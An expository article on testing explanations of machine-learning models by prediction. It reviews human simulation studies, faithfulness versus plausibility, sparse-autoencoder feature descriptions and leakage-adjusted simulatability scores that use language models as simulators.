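# Scoring explanations by prediction: from human simulation tests to language-model scores for neurons and features

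## What it means to test an explanation by prediction

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model produces the outputs it does. It is needed because developers train modern models, which have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, on data, and nobody writes down the rules the models end up following. Some explanations highlight the input words that counted most, others show similar past cases, and others give a sentence or two of reasons in plain English. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) reviewed the field in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* and found little consensus on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. They thought that much of the practice rested on a sense that "you'll know it when you see it".

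A prediction test is one way to measure how good an explanation is. Someone studies the explanation and then predicts what the model will do on inputs they have not seen. If the explanation carries information about the model, it should improve the predictions. Researchers first ran these tests with people, and since 2023 they have increasingly used language models to make the predictions.

### Neurons, features and their descriptions

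Some explanations concern a model's output, such as a refused loan. Others concern a single part inside the network, and these need some vocabulary.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then transforms. A neuron is a small computing element in one of these layers. For every token it produces one number, its activation, which shows how strongly it responds to that token. The activation might be 0 on one word and 6.2 on the next, for example. A description is a short, plain-language statement of what the neuron responds to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, described as 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. If the description is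 right, the neuron should respond strongly to "is" in "the capital of Texas is Austin" and barely at all to the same word in "the soup is cold". A prediction test had already selected this description from 20 candidates drafted by a language model. For each neuron, the researchers who built the collection of descriptions kept the candidate that best allowed another model to predict the true activations.

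Plenty of neurons have no such tidy description. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in its older model GPT-2 in 2023, and the announcement, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, came with a warning that one neuron may stand for many unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to this. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a few active features out of a very large pool. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Let x be the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one token. The SAE first computes an activation for each feature i:

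fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The SAE then tries to rebuild x by adding up the active features, each of which has its own learned direction dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to exactly zero on most tokens. λ sets the balance between the two. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in all three.

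One of the 34 million features responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that it corresponds to a specific combination of neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges, nearby tourist attractions and other monuments. The description "the Golden Gate Bridge" therefore fits the strongest activations very well but becomes less accurate as the activations weaken.

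Researchers have not settled whether features are better objects of study than neurons. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to say how effective SAEs are. Arora and colleagues traced which parts of a model produce a given behavior and found that neurons gave explanations as compact as SAE features did. Researchers write and score descriptions of both in much the same way, so "unit" here means either.

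### Liking an explanation and using it

Suppose a bank has a classifier that marks loan applications "approve" or "refuse". It marks "refuse" on the application of a woman who earns 40,000 a year, owes 24,000 and moved into her flat eight months ago. The one-line explanation is that her debts exceed half her income.

One way to evaluate the explanation is to ask a hundred people to rate it from 1 to 5. Most would probably rate it highly, since a human loan officer might give the same reason. But suppose the classifier ignores debts and marks "refuse" for anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year. The ratings would be the same, because the question doesn't depend on what the classifier does.

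A prediction test does depend on it. The same hundred people read the line and then predict the classifier's output for new applicants. One applicant owes almost nothing and moved last month. Readers who trust the line predict "approve", but the classifier outputs "refuse". Another has heavy debts and has lived in the same house for ten years, and the readers are wrong again. They might well have done better with no explanation. The line "she has lived at her address for less than a year" sounds arbitrary and could easily get poor ratings, but readers who had it would predict correctly every time.

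Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected ratings of explanations and predictions of a model's output from the same kind of participants. They did not find that the ratings indicated how much an explanation helped participants predict the output.

Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. There are two standard ways to test how well someone can do this, with or without an explanation to help. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a new input, as in the test with the new applicants. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, and then predicts the output after a change to the input. For the woman in the example, the question could be what the classifier would output if she owed only 5,000.

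Forward and counterfactual simulation both come from Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose versions differed slightly from later ones. In their forward simulation, a person received an explanation and an input and had to reproduce the model's output. An explanation of that same input may give away the answer, so later designs use new inputs. In their counterfactual task, the person had to say what would need to change for the model to give a different output, such as approving a loan applicant it had rejected. Hase and Bansal instead had people predict the model's output on an edited input, because collecting and checking people's own edits is hard to do at scale. Most later work has kept their version.

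### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim placed these tests within a wider scheme that sorts evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If the explanations are meant to help doctors make diagnoses, researchers have doctors use them to diagnose and check whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations from other humans help with the same task. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence available, but it takes a lot of experts' time.

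Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks, so participants need no special training. It includes forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, and what Doshi-Velez and Kim call binary forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the one they find better. Both ways of evaluating the loan explanation are therefore human-grounded, so a reader told only that researchers "evaluated the method with people" cannot tell which one they used.

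Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher measures a chosen formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few variables a model uses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the proxies used at this last level most appropriate for kinds of models that have "already been validated", for instance in human-grounded experiments. If earlier experiments have shown that people can follow short decision trees, a researcher can keep improving short decision trees without recruiting new participants each time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical, though neither circumstance makes the proxy more accurate.

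A prediction test with a language model as simulator fits this scheme awkwardly, because forward simulation is a human-grounded task but no human performs it. The score is best read as a proxy for how much the explanation would help a person. Researchers then have to check, with people and for the kind of explanation in question, that higher scores go with more help. Agreement with people may not matter for explanations that only another program uses. Such explanations fall outside Doshi-Velez and Kim's subject, since they define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human, but their more general rule that the evaluation should match the claim still applies. Someone who claims only that descriptions are useful to software can validate them on software, but that doesn't show that people understand the model better.

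### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In the loan example, the explanation about debts was plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the forecast. They suggest that this may be the worst case. They also argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

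Testing an explanation by prediction rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption in much of the literature and left open whether it is true. If it is, an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's is unfaithful. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, researchers can run it and count how often its outputs agree with the original model's. They can't run an explanation written in English, but a person can read it and work out what it implies for a new input, which is called forward simulation.

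In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, which contradicts that principle. The counterfactual question exposed an inconsistency that rereading the explanation would not have, because the principle is respectable in itself.

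Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for explanation methods, treat predictability as a necessary condition because a wholly faithful and complete explanation would let a reader predict the model accurately. A true but partial explanation might not improve predictions, so a poor result means that the explanation is either wrong or too incomplete to help, and the score alone cannot show which.

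The inference from successful prediction to a correct explanation is weaker still. Mills and colleagues imagine a model that usually answers calculus questions correctly, paired with "explanations" that are just calculus lessons. A reader who has had the lessons will predict the model's answers well but learn nothing about how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon judge when to trust the system better than they could without the highlighting, even though every highlight misrepresents what the system relied on.

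Researchers still disagree about whether prediction tests measure faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues build a measure of faithfulness directly on prediction. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, call simulatability a special case of faithfulness but use it to measure usefulness. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, treat it as a measure of usefulness to a reader, as opposed to internal faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats every test of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. Poché and colleagues' reading seems the safest, because the test measures how much a text helped a particular reader on particular questions. Inferring faithfulness from that result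 requires ruling out the other ways the text could have helped.

### The parts of a prediction test

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a compact notation for the counterfactual version. A predictor P sees the original input x, the model's answer y and a changed input x′, and makes a first guess, P(x, y, x′). It then makes a second guess with the explanation e added, P(x, y, e, x′). Any difference in accuracy between the two is the effect of the explanation. Behind a formula like this, and behind any other prediction test, are five choices that can each move the result:

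- The simulator is the person or model that reads the explanation and makes the predictions. What it already knows matters a great deal. When Hong and Roth used language models as simulators, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker one by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15, since the stronger one had guessed more of the answers beforehand.
- The thing predicted may be the model's output or the activation of one unit inside it. These can come apart. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on periods, which might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or might be keeping count of sentences. The description "periods" predicts its activations equally well either way.
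- The test items are the inputs on which the simulator has to predict. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a test on only the strongest activations would flatter the description. Items can also stray too far from what the explanation covers. Mayne and colleagues cite a case where a model explains, by comparing weights, that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A simulator can follow the explanation perfectly and still not know what the model's figure for the dollar bill is.
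- The baseline is the score on the same items without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room that was left for improvement, (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀), where A₀ is accuracy without the explanation and A₁ accuracy with it. A rise from 60 to 80 percent and a rise from 90 to 95 percent both come out at 0.5. For units the baseline can be startlingly high. In the smallest of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, with about a million features, the average feature is inactive on more than 99.9 percent of tokens, so a simulator that always answered "inactive" would almost never be wrong.
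- The purpose is what the score is for. Mills and colleagues had in mind a fast first screening of explanation methods, which can tolerate a fair number of mistakes. A bank that has to tell a refused applicant the actual reason needs far stronger evidence, and probably an application-grounded test.

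## How people were tested, and what the tests found

Hase and Bansal wanted to measure how much an explanation by itself adds to a person's predictions, which in their view no earlier study had managed. They used two neural networks. One labels sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicts from a short table of facts about a person whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The networks are right about 81 and 83 percent of the time. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. For each test, a participant worked with one of the two networks and one of five explanation methods:

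- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Participants saw the five features (words or table entries) it had selected, with their weights.
- Anchor looks for a short rule, such as the presence of one particular word, under which the model almost always gives the same output.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits to the input that ends with the model's output flipping.
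- Prototype is a classifier in its own right. It gives an input the class of the most similar case in a learned stock of cases, and its explanation consists of that case and the features that mattered most to the match.
- Composite combines the other four.

### The two tests, phase by phase

The forward test has four phases:

1. The participant studies 16 examples. Each shows an input, the correct label and the model's output, without an explanation.
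2. The participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The participant returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the model's output again for the inputs from phase 2, still without looking back.

The effect of the explanations is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2.

In the counterfactual test, the participant sees an input, its correct label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicts the model's output for the edited version. After 16 or 32 predictions, the participant goes through the same items again, this time with an explanation of the model's output on each original input. The test has no separate learning phases.

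One original sentence was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the network labeled positive. A program swapped some words for similar ones, producing "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a smaller negative weight to "sucks". Since both positive words were still there after the edit, a reader could work out that the label would probably stay positive, and it did. Participants with LIME or Prototype explanations got three of six predictions right in the first round and five of six in the second.

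In another item, the network labeled a sentence about "a bittersweet film" positive, and Anchor's entire explanation was the word "bittersweet". The edit changed that word to "teary", so the rule no longer applied and gave no clue to what the network would do. The label flipped to negative. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted this after reading their explanations, and accuracy was no higher than in the first round for any method.

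### Four controls

Hase and Bansal tested participants on inputs other than the explained ones, because an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME's display, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. Three earlier studies had explained and tested the same inputs. In the counterfactual test, the explanation is of the original input, whose output the participant already knows.

In the baseline, people see the same examples without explanations, because watching a model handle 16 cases teaches them something about it. If the baseline had no examples, all of that learning would look like an effect of the explanations.

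The test inputs also include equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The model is therefore wrong on half of them, and someone who knew every correct label but nothing about the model would score 50 percent. Without this balance, a participant could agree with the income network most of the time just by working out who probably earns more than $50,000. In the counterfactual test, each edited input has an even chance of keeping the original output, so always answering "no change" also scores 50 percent.

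Finally, participants have to make a prediction on every input. Suppose an Anchor rule covers 2 of 32 test inputs. If people could skip the other 30, they might get those 2 right and score 100 percent, even though the rule didn't help them with the rest.

These controls do not rule out an effect of practice. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a study of image classifiers, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always did the round without explanations first, so in the second round they had more practice as well as explanations. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, reused the design and acknowledged the problem, but argued that comparisons between methods remain fair because participants get the same practice with every method. If practice does raise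 second-round scores, it makes gains look bigger than they are. That makes Hase and Bansal's positive findings less secure and does little to explain why some methods showed no gain.

### Few clear gains

The 32 students produced 2,166 usable responses. Hase and Bansal analyzed them once by dataset and once by type of test. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the 95 percent margin of error.

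| Method | Movie reviews | Income table | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
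| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are distinguishable from zero. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 points (p = .014), and Prototype raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.53 points (p = .032). Even these results are somewhat tentative, because the table holds twenty estimates. If none of the methods had any effect, about one estimate would still be significant at p < .05 by chance.

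The other eighteen results don't show that the explanations were useless. An estimate of +7.4 ± 9.4 is compatible with either a large benefit or a small harm. Hase and Bansal make this point too, and interpret their results as evidence that many methods may not noticeably help.

### Ratings and predictive help come apart

The participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for the model's output. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal could compare each rating with the same participant's accompanying prediction. On the movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. On the income data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero but don't rule out a modest relationship. Composite explanations were among the best rated on both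 datasets but had no clear effect on accuracy on either.

The later study by Schoenegger and colleagues found a sharper split between how highly people rated explanations and how accurately they predicted with them. The 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, predicted whether detectors would classify a text as written by a person or a machine. They rated LIME above Anchor and SHAP, a method that gives every word an importance score. But their accuracy with LIME fell from 74.1 to 64.4 percent, the only statistically significant change in the study. The researchers suspect that length may have played a part, since LIME listed only the ten most influential words.

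People's confidence can be similarly misleading. Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after reading the model's explanation of an earlier answer. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

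These studies could not control how correct the explanations were. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They drew random-looking curves, each with an added peak or dip that determined its class. A heatmap on the curve was supposed to mark the section with the peak or dip, and 200 participants used it to predict the verdicts of a simulated AI. Depending on the group, the heatmap overlapped the right section by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. In the 55 percent group, participants predicted correctly 52.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance, but 37 percent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Participants' ratings correlated weakly or moderately with their accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly not at all when the heatmaps were partly wrong. The ratings were therefore least informative about bad explanations,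 which an evaluation most needs to catch.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested explanations with no new content. Their 189 participants practiced choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. Participants found the empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones, but those who got the useful ones made smaller errors on a later test. The experiment measured skill at the task and didn't ask participants to predict a model's behavior, so it is evidence only that satisfaction ratings can fail to reflect how useful an explanation is.

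### When explanations helped, and with what

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned until the prediction phase, and poor memory could hide a real benefit of the explanations. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by giving people a test item after every two training items.

They also gave participants much more access to the model. The task was to predict whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, a judgment people themselves get right only about 60 percent of the time. After each guess, participants had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its answer, and they could watch the output change as they typed. During training, most groups also saw highlights on the words that had counted toward the output, which were removed for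 the test items. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each person saw the classifier's output on about 225 different texts.

Explanations still did not improve predictions. Participants predicted the output of BERT, a neural language model, with 57.1 percent accuracy without explanations, 56.4 percent with LIME and 56.6 percent with integrated gradients, another method of scoring words. The result was more surprising for a linear model, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, because researchers often call such models interpretable by nature. Participants who saw the weights predicted its output correctly 54.5 percent of the time, against 53.1 percent for those who didn't, a difference easily explained by chance.

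Some explanations did help people edit reviews to lower a model's confidence. On test items, people who had seen the linear model's weights during training cut its confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for those who had not, though the difference was borderline. The clearest gain came when Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed participants its word weights and the 20 strongest words for each class. These participants cut BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on test items, compared with 9.2 for the group without explanations, and flipped its answer on 31.6 percent of reviews instead of 12.4. But they predicted BERT's answers with only 55.7 percent accuracy, slightly below the group without explanations.

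Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations, for instance that a certain word points to "fake", without being able to judge how all the words in a review add up. Those associations are enough for editing a review, but predicting the model's output requires judging all the words together. A null result in a prediction test therefore doesn't mean that people learned nothing about the model.

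Colin and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on what the model is doing. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested six methods that produce heatmaps over images. Different people took part with and without explanations, which removes the practice problem. Each person went through three rounds of 5 training images and 7 test images, and the explanations appeared only in training. To spare people's memory, they could look back at the training images during the test. The score for a method is a ratio:

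Utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A value of 1 means no benefit. The study averages it, in effect, over the three rounds.

In one task, the classifier was supposed to separate huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The best method on this task, Grad-CAM, scored 1.34. In another, the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople find hard to tell apart, and the best methods scored 1.13. In the last, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method scored above 1.00. The ranking of methods also differed between tasks. The Saliency method was one of the two weakest on the huskies and one of the two best on the leaves.

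Colin and colleagues favor the explanation that a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier uses, but not which property of that part matters. Highlighting the snow behind a wolf is enough to reveal the classifier's whole rule, but a viewer who sees a fox's ear highlighted still doesn't know what about the ear matters. Consistent with this, methods helped less when the highlighted regions looked alike in the two classes. With only three tasks, though, that pattern could have other causes.

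The study added a control that Hase and Bansal lacked. One group saw heatmaps of whatever was visually striking in the image, computed without reference to the classifier. If explanations worked only by making people pay closer attention, these heatmaps should have helped too. Their utility scores were 0.95 on the huskies, 1.02 on the leaves and 0.94 on the foxes. The study also compared utility with a standard automatic measure of faithfulness, which removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest and records how far the classifier's score drops. Methods that did better on the automatic measure did not help people more, and if anything they helped slightly less.

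The form of the explanation can matter as much as the method. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) gave 340 people either a decision tree or a set of weights to explain a classifier. For a mushroom classifier, people who could see the tree predicted correctly 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.6 percent for people with the weights. When people had to recall the tree from memory, accuracy fell to 63.9 percent. But when people had to change one property of a wine to flip the output of a wine-quality classifier, they succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with weights and 26.8 percent with trees.

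### What the tests took for granted

In all these experiments, an explanation helps only if the person reading it understands it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's weights are a perfectly faithful explanation, since running them reproduces every output. The weights are useless in a simulation test because people can't make sense of them. People given the same kind of explanation also differ in how well they predict. Of the 51 people Baer and colleagues gave fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the outputs correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance.

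Even a good score is imperfect evidence of understanding. When Baer and colleagues asked those 23 people what pattern the AI used, only 12 named the right one, nine named a wrong one, and two reported none. Some may have known the pattern without being able to put it into words, and others may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the pattern.

Participants also have to be able to do the task. Hase and Bansal required some coursework because their explanations involved probabilities, and they screened participants for understanding of the method and the procedure. Arora and colleagues mention an earlier study of models that estimate property prices, in which people could simulate a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight. When a test like that shows no benefit from an explanation, the explanation may be poor, or the arithmetic may be too hard to do in one's head.

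Hase and Bansal's test and the two studies discussed alongside it here measure the gain from having an explanation over having none. Results are harder to interpret without that comparison. For example, every group in Baer and colleagues' study had a heatmap, so the study can't show whether the worst heatmaps were merely uninformative or drew people away from the right part of the curve.

### Cost and noise

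Hase and Bansal paid students $15 an hour and collected 39 complete or partial tests, as some students took a second one. That is about four tests for each of the ten combinations of method and dataset, which largely explains the wide margins in the table. Halving those margins would take roughly four times as many tests, because margins shrink with the square root of the amount of data. Baer and colleagues calculated that they needed 50 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. Comparing separate groups, as they did, takes more people than testing each person twice, but the difference between four tests and 50 people is still large.

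Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 on 173 people, who each worked for 90 minutes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues paid people £7 each for an average of 51 minutes, and excluded another 300 who failed a simple comprehension check. Colin and colleagues used sessions of five to eight minutes, which reduced the cost to about $50 per method and task.

Human testing is affordable for comparing six heatmap methods, but each description of a single neuron is a separate explanation that needs its own test. At $50 per description, testing all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 would cost more than $15 million. Poché and colleagues say researchers have recently turned to language models as simulators because human studies are hard to scale up.

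## The first models used in place of people

Programs replaced people in prediction tests several years before anyone used them to score a neuron description. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives some examples. The 2018 paper that introduced Anchors, for instance, compared it with LIME using two hand-written rules. One rule checked whether a new input met an Anchor's condition. The other applied LIME's weighted sum to the new input and checked that this input was close to the one LIME had explained.

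Simple rules like these can't apply an explanation written in ordinary English. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead used a language model in place of the human reader. At the time, most researchers graded English explanations by how many phrases they shared with human-written ones. If the correct answer to a question was A but the model answered B, an explanation arguing for A would probably get a better grade than one arguing for B, even though it doesn't explain why the model chose B.

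### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues worked with two tasks. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A "task model" answers the questions and supplies an explanation with each answer. The simulator is T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) takes six steps:

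1. Run the task model and record its output and explanation for every input.
2. Train the simulator to predict the task model's output, right or wrong, from the input and the explanation. During training, hide either the input or the explanation on a random share of the items. Otherwise the simulator leans too heavily on explanations and does badly when it has only the input.
3. On test items, let the simulator predict the output from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone.
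4. Work out the gain for each item. It is +1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference.
5. Split the items by whether the explanation alone was enough for a right prediction. If it was, the item counts as leaking.
6. Average the gains within each group, then average the two group means.

In symbols, let x be the input, ê the explanation and ŷ the task model's output, and let 1[ŷ | …] equal 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ correctly from what follows the bar and 0 if it doesn't. Then for item i:

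gᵢ = 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, êᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ]

kᵢ = 1[ŷᵢ | êᵢ]

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ gᵢ over the n₀ items with kᵢ = 0

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ gᵢ over the n₁ items with kᵢ = 1

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Hase and colleagues separate leaking items from nonleaking ones because the simulator sees an explanation of the output it has to predict. Hase and Bansal had avoided this by testing people on inputs other than the ones explained. Hase and colleagues wanted a score that leaking items would not dominate, but they don't regard leaking as a fault in itself. By their simulator's estimate, human-written explanations leak on about 85 percent of the CommonsenseQA items and 97 percent of the SNLI items.

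Take eight invented loan applications. "Refused because her debts are too high" leaks, while "he moved last month" might not.

| Item | Explanation alone | Input alone | Input and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | +1 |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | +1 |
| 4 | right | right | right | 0 |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | +1 |
| 6 | right | right | right | 0 |
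| 7 | wrong | right | wrong | −1 |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The simulator is right on four items with the input alone and on six with the explanation added, a plain gain of 25 percentage points. For LAS, items 1 to 6 form the leaking group, where the explanations give away the answer, and their mean gain is 3/6 = 0.5. The explanations didn't help on items 7 and 8, which form the other group and have a mean gain of −1/2 = −0.5. LAS is the average of the two means, ½ (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.

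The example also shows a weakness of LAS, which is that a few explanations can determine much of the score. Item 7 carries a quarter of the total weight, while each leaking item carries a twelfth. When 97 percent of explanations leak, half the score depends on the remaining 3 percent. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) points out that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks and can be high if all but one do.

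The simulator's accuracy could be high even when LAS was low or negative. On SNLI, the simulator predicted one task model's outputs with 99.97 percent accuracy when it had the explanations, but LAS was only 4.3 points, with a margin of 4.1. For another task model, which wrote its explanations without referring to its own answer, accuracy was 93.7 percent and LAS was −15.8. This model's non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. The best method wrote a separate explanation for every possible answer before choosing one. Its LAS was 6.7 on SNLI and 10.3 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 4.3 and 14.7 for human-written explanations.

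These numbers are rather unstable. When Hase and colleagues repeated the procedure with new random seeds, the −15.8 became −5.6 and then −4.7. When they used RoBERTa-Large, a different language model, as the simulator on SNLI, the score for human-written explanations dropped from 4.3 to −1.1, so whether an explanation counts as helpful can depend on which model is the simulator.

### Checking the simulator against people

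Three of the four authors then took the simulator's place on 600 items, less than 1 percent of the data. Each item needed three predictions, so they gave 1,800 responses. They drew roles at random, and nobody saw the same item in two roles. Unlike T5, they had no training period.

The rank correlation between T5 and the authors, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.53 for whether an explanation leaked and 0.29 for the gain on each item. The explanation helped T5 on 159 items, and it helped the authors on 50 of those. It made no difference to the authors on 104 of the others, often because they could already predict the output from the input. Explanations that confused T5 often didn't confuse the authors.

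A correlation of 0.29 is too low to judge a single explanation by, though averages over thousands of items could still be informative. The check covered explanations from only two sources, people and the best-scoring task model, so it doesn't show whether human simulators would have ranked all the methods in the same order.

People and models were also each better at predicting answers from their own kind, by an average of 12.83 percentage points. Some of this difference may come from T5's training on the task models' outputs, but it still suggests that a model may get more out of another model's explanation than a person would.

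Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 for 200 items per task. The ratings hardly followed the gains in prediction on individual items. Among leaking explanations on CommonsenseQA, the average rating was 2.39 where the explanation had hurt T5's prediction, 2.65 where it had made no difference and 2.58 where it had helped. The best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer, which suggests that raters reward explanations for restating the answer. Hase and Bansal had already found ratings to be a poor guide to how much an explanation helps prediction, so the mismatch between ratings and gains doesn't count heavily against LAS.

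Later papers described the human check more favorably than its results justify. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) cites it as showing a "moderate to high correlation" with human scores among both experts and crowdworkers. That description is accurate for leakage, and the simulator's plain accuracy had some relation to the ratings, but LAS did not. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) calls simulatability scores a "reliable measure" of usefulness to an end user, citing Hase and colleagues among others.

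*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* also changed the test. It had the simulator predict the correct answer instead of the model's answer, because the experiments added so much noise that the model's outputs often became impossible to simulate. *REV* (2022) notes that this variant does not account for leakage. The variant also no longer tests whether anyone can predict the model, since a good explanation of the subject matter would be enough to score well.

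Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, noticed a change in interpretation too. Researchers had treated the result as a sign of plausibility when the simulator was a person, but began to treat it as a sign of faithfulness when the simulator was a model. That newer interpretation assumes that the simulator reasons much as the task model does. Chan and colleagues also tested scores of this kind, without the leakage adjustment, on "explanations" that only restated the model's answer, which should produce the largest possible gain. On SNLI, the gain was 9.1 points with simulators that, like T5, were pretrained on large amounts of text, compared with 54.8 points with simulators trained from scratch.

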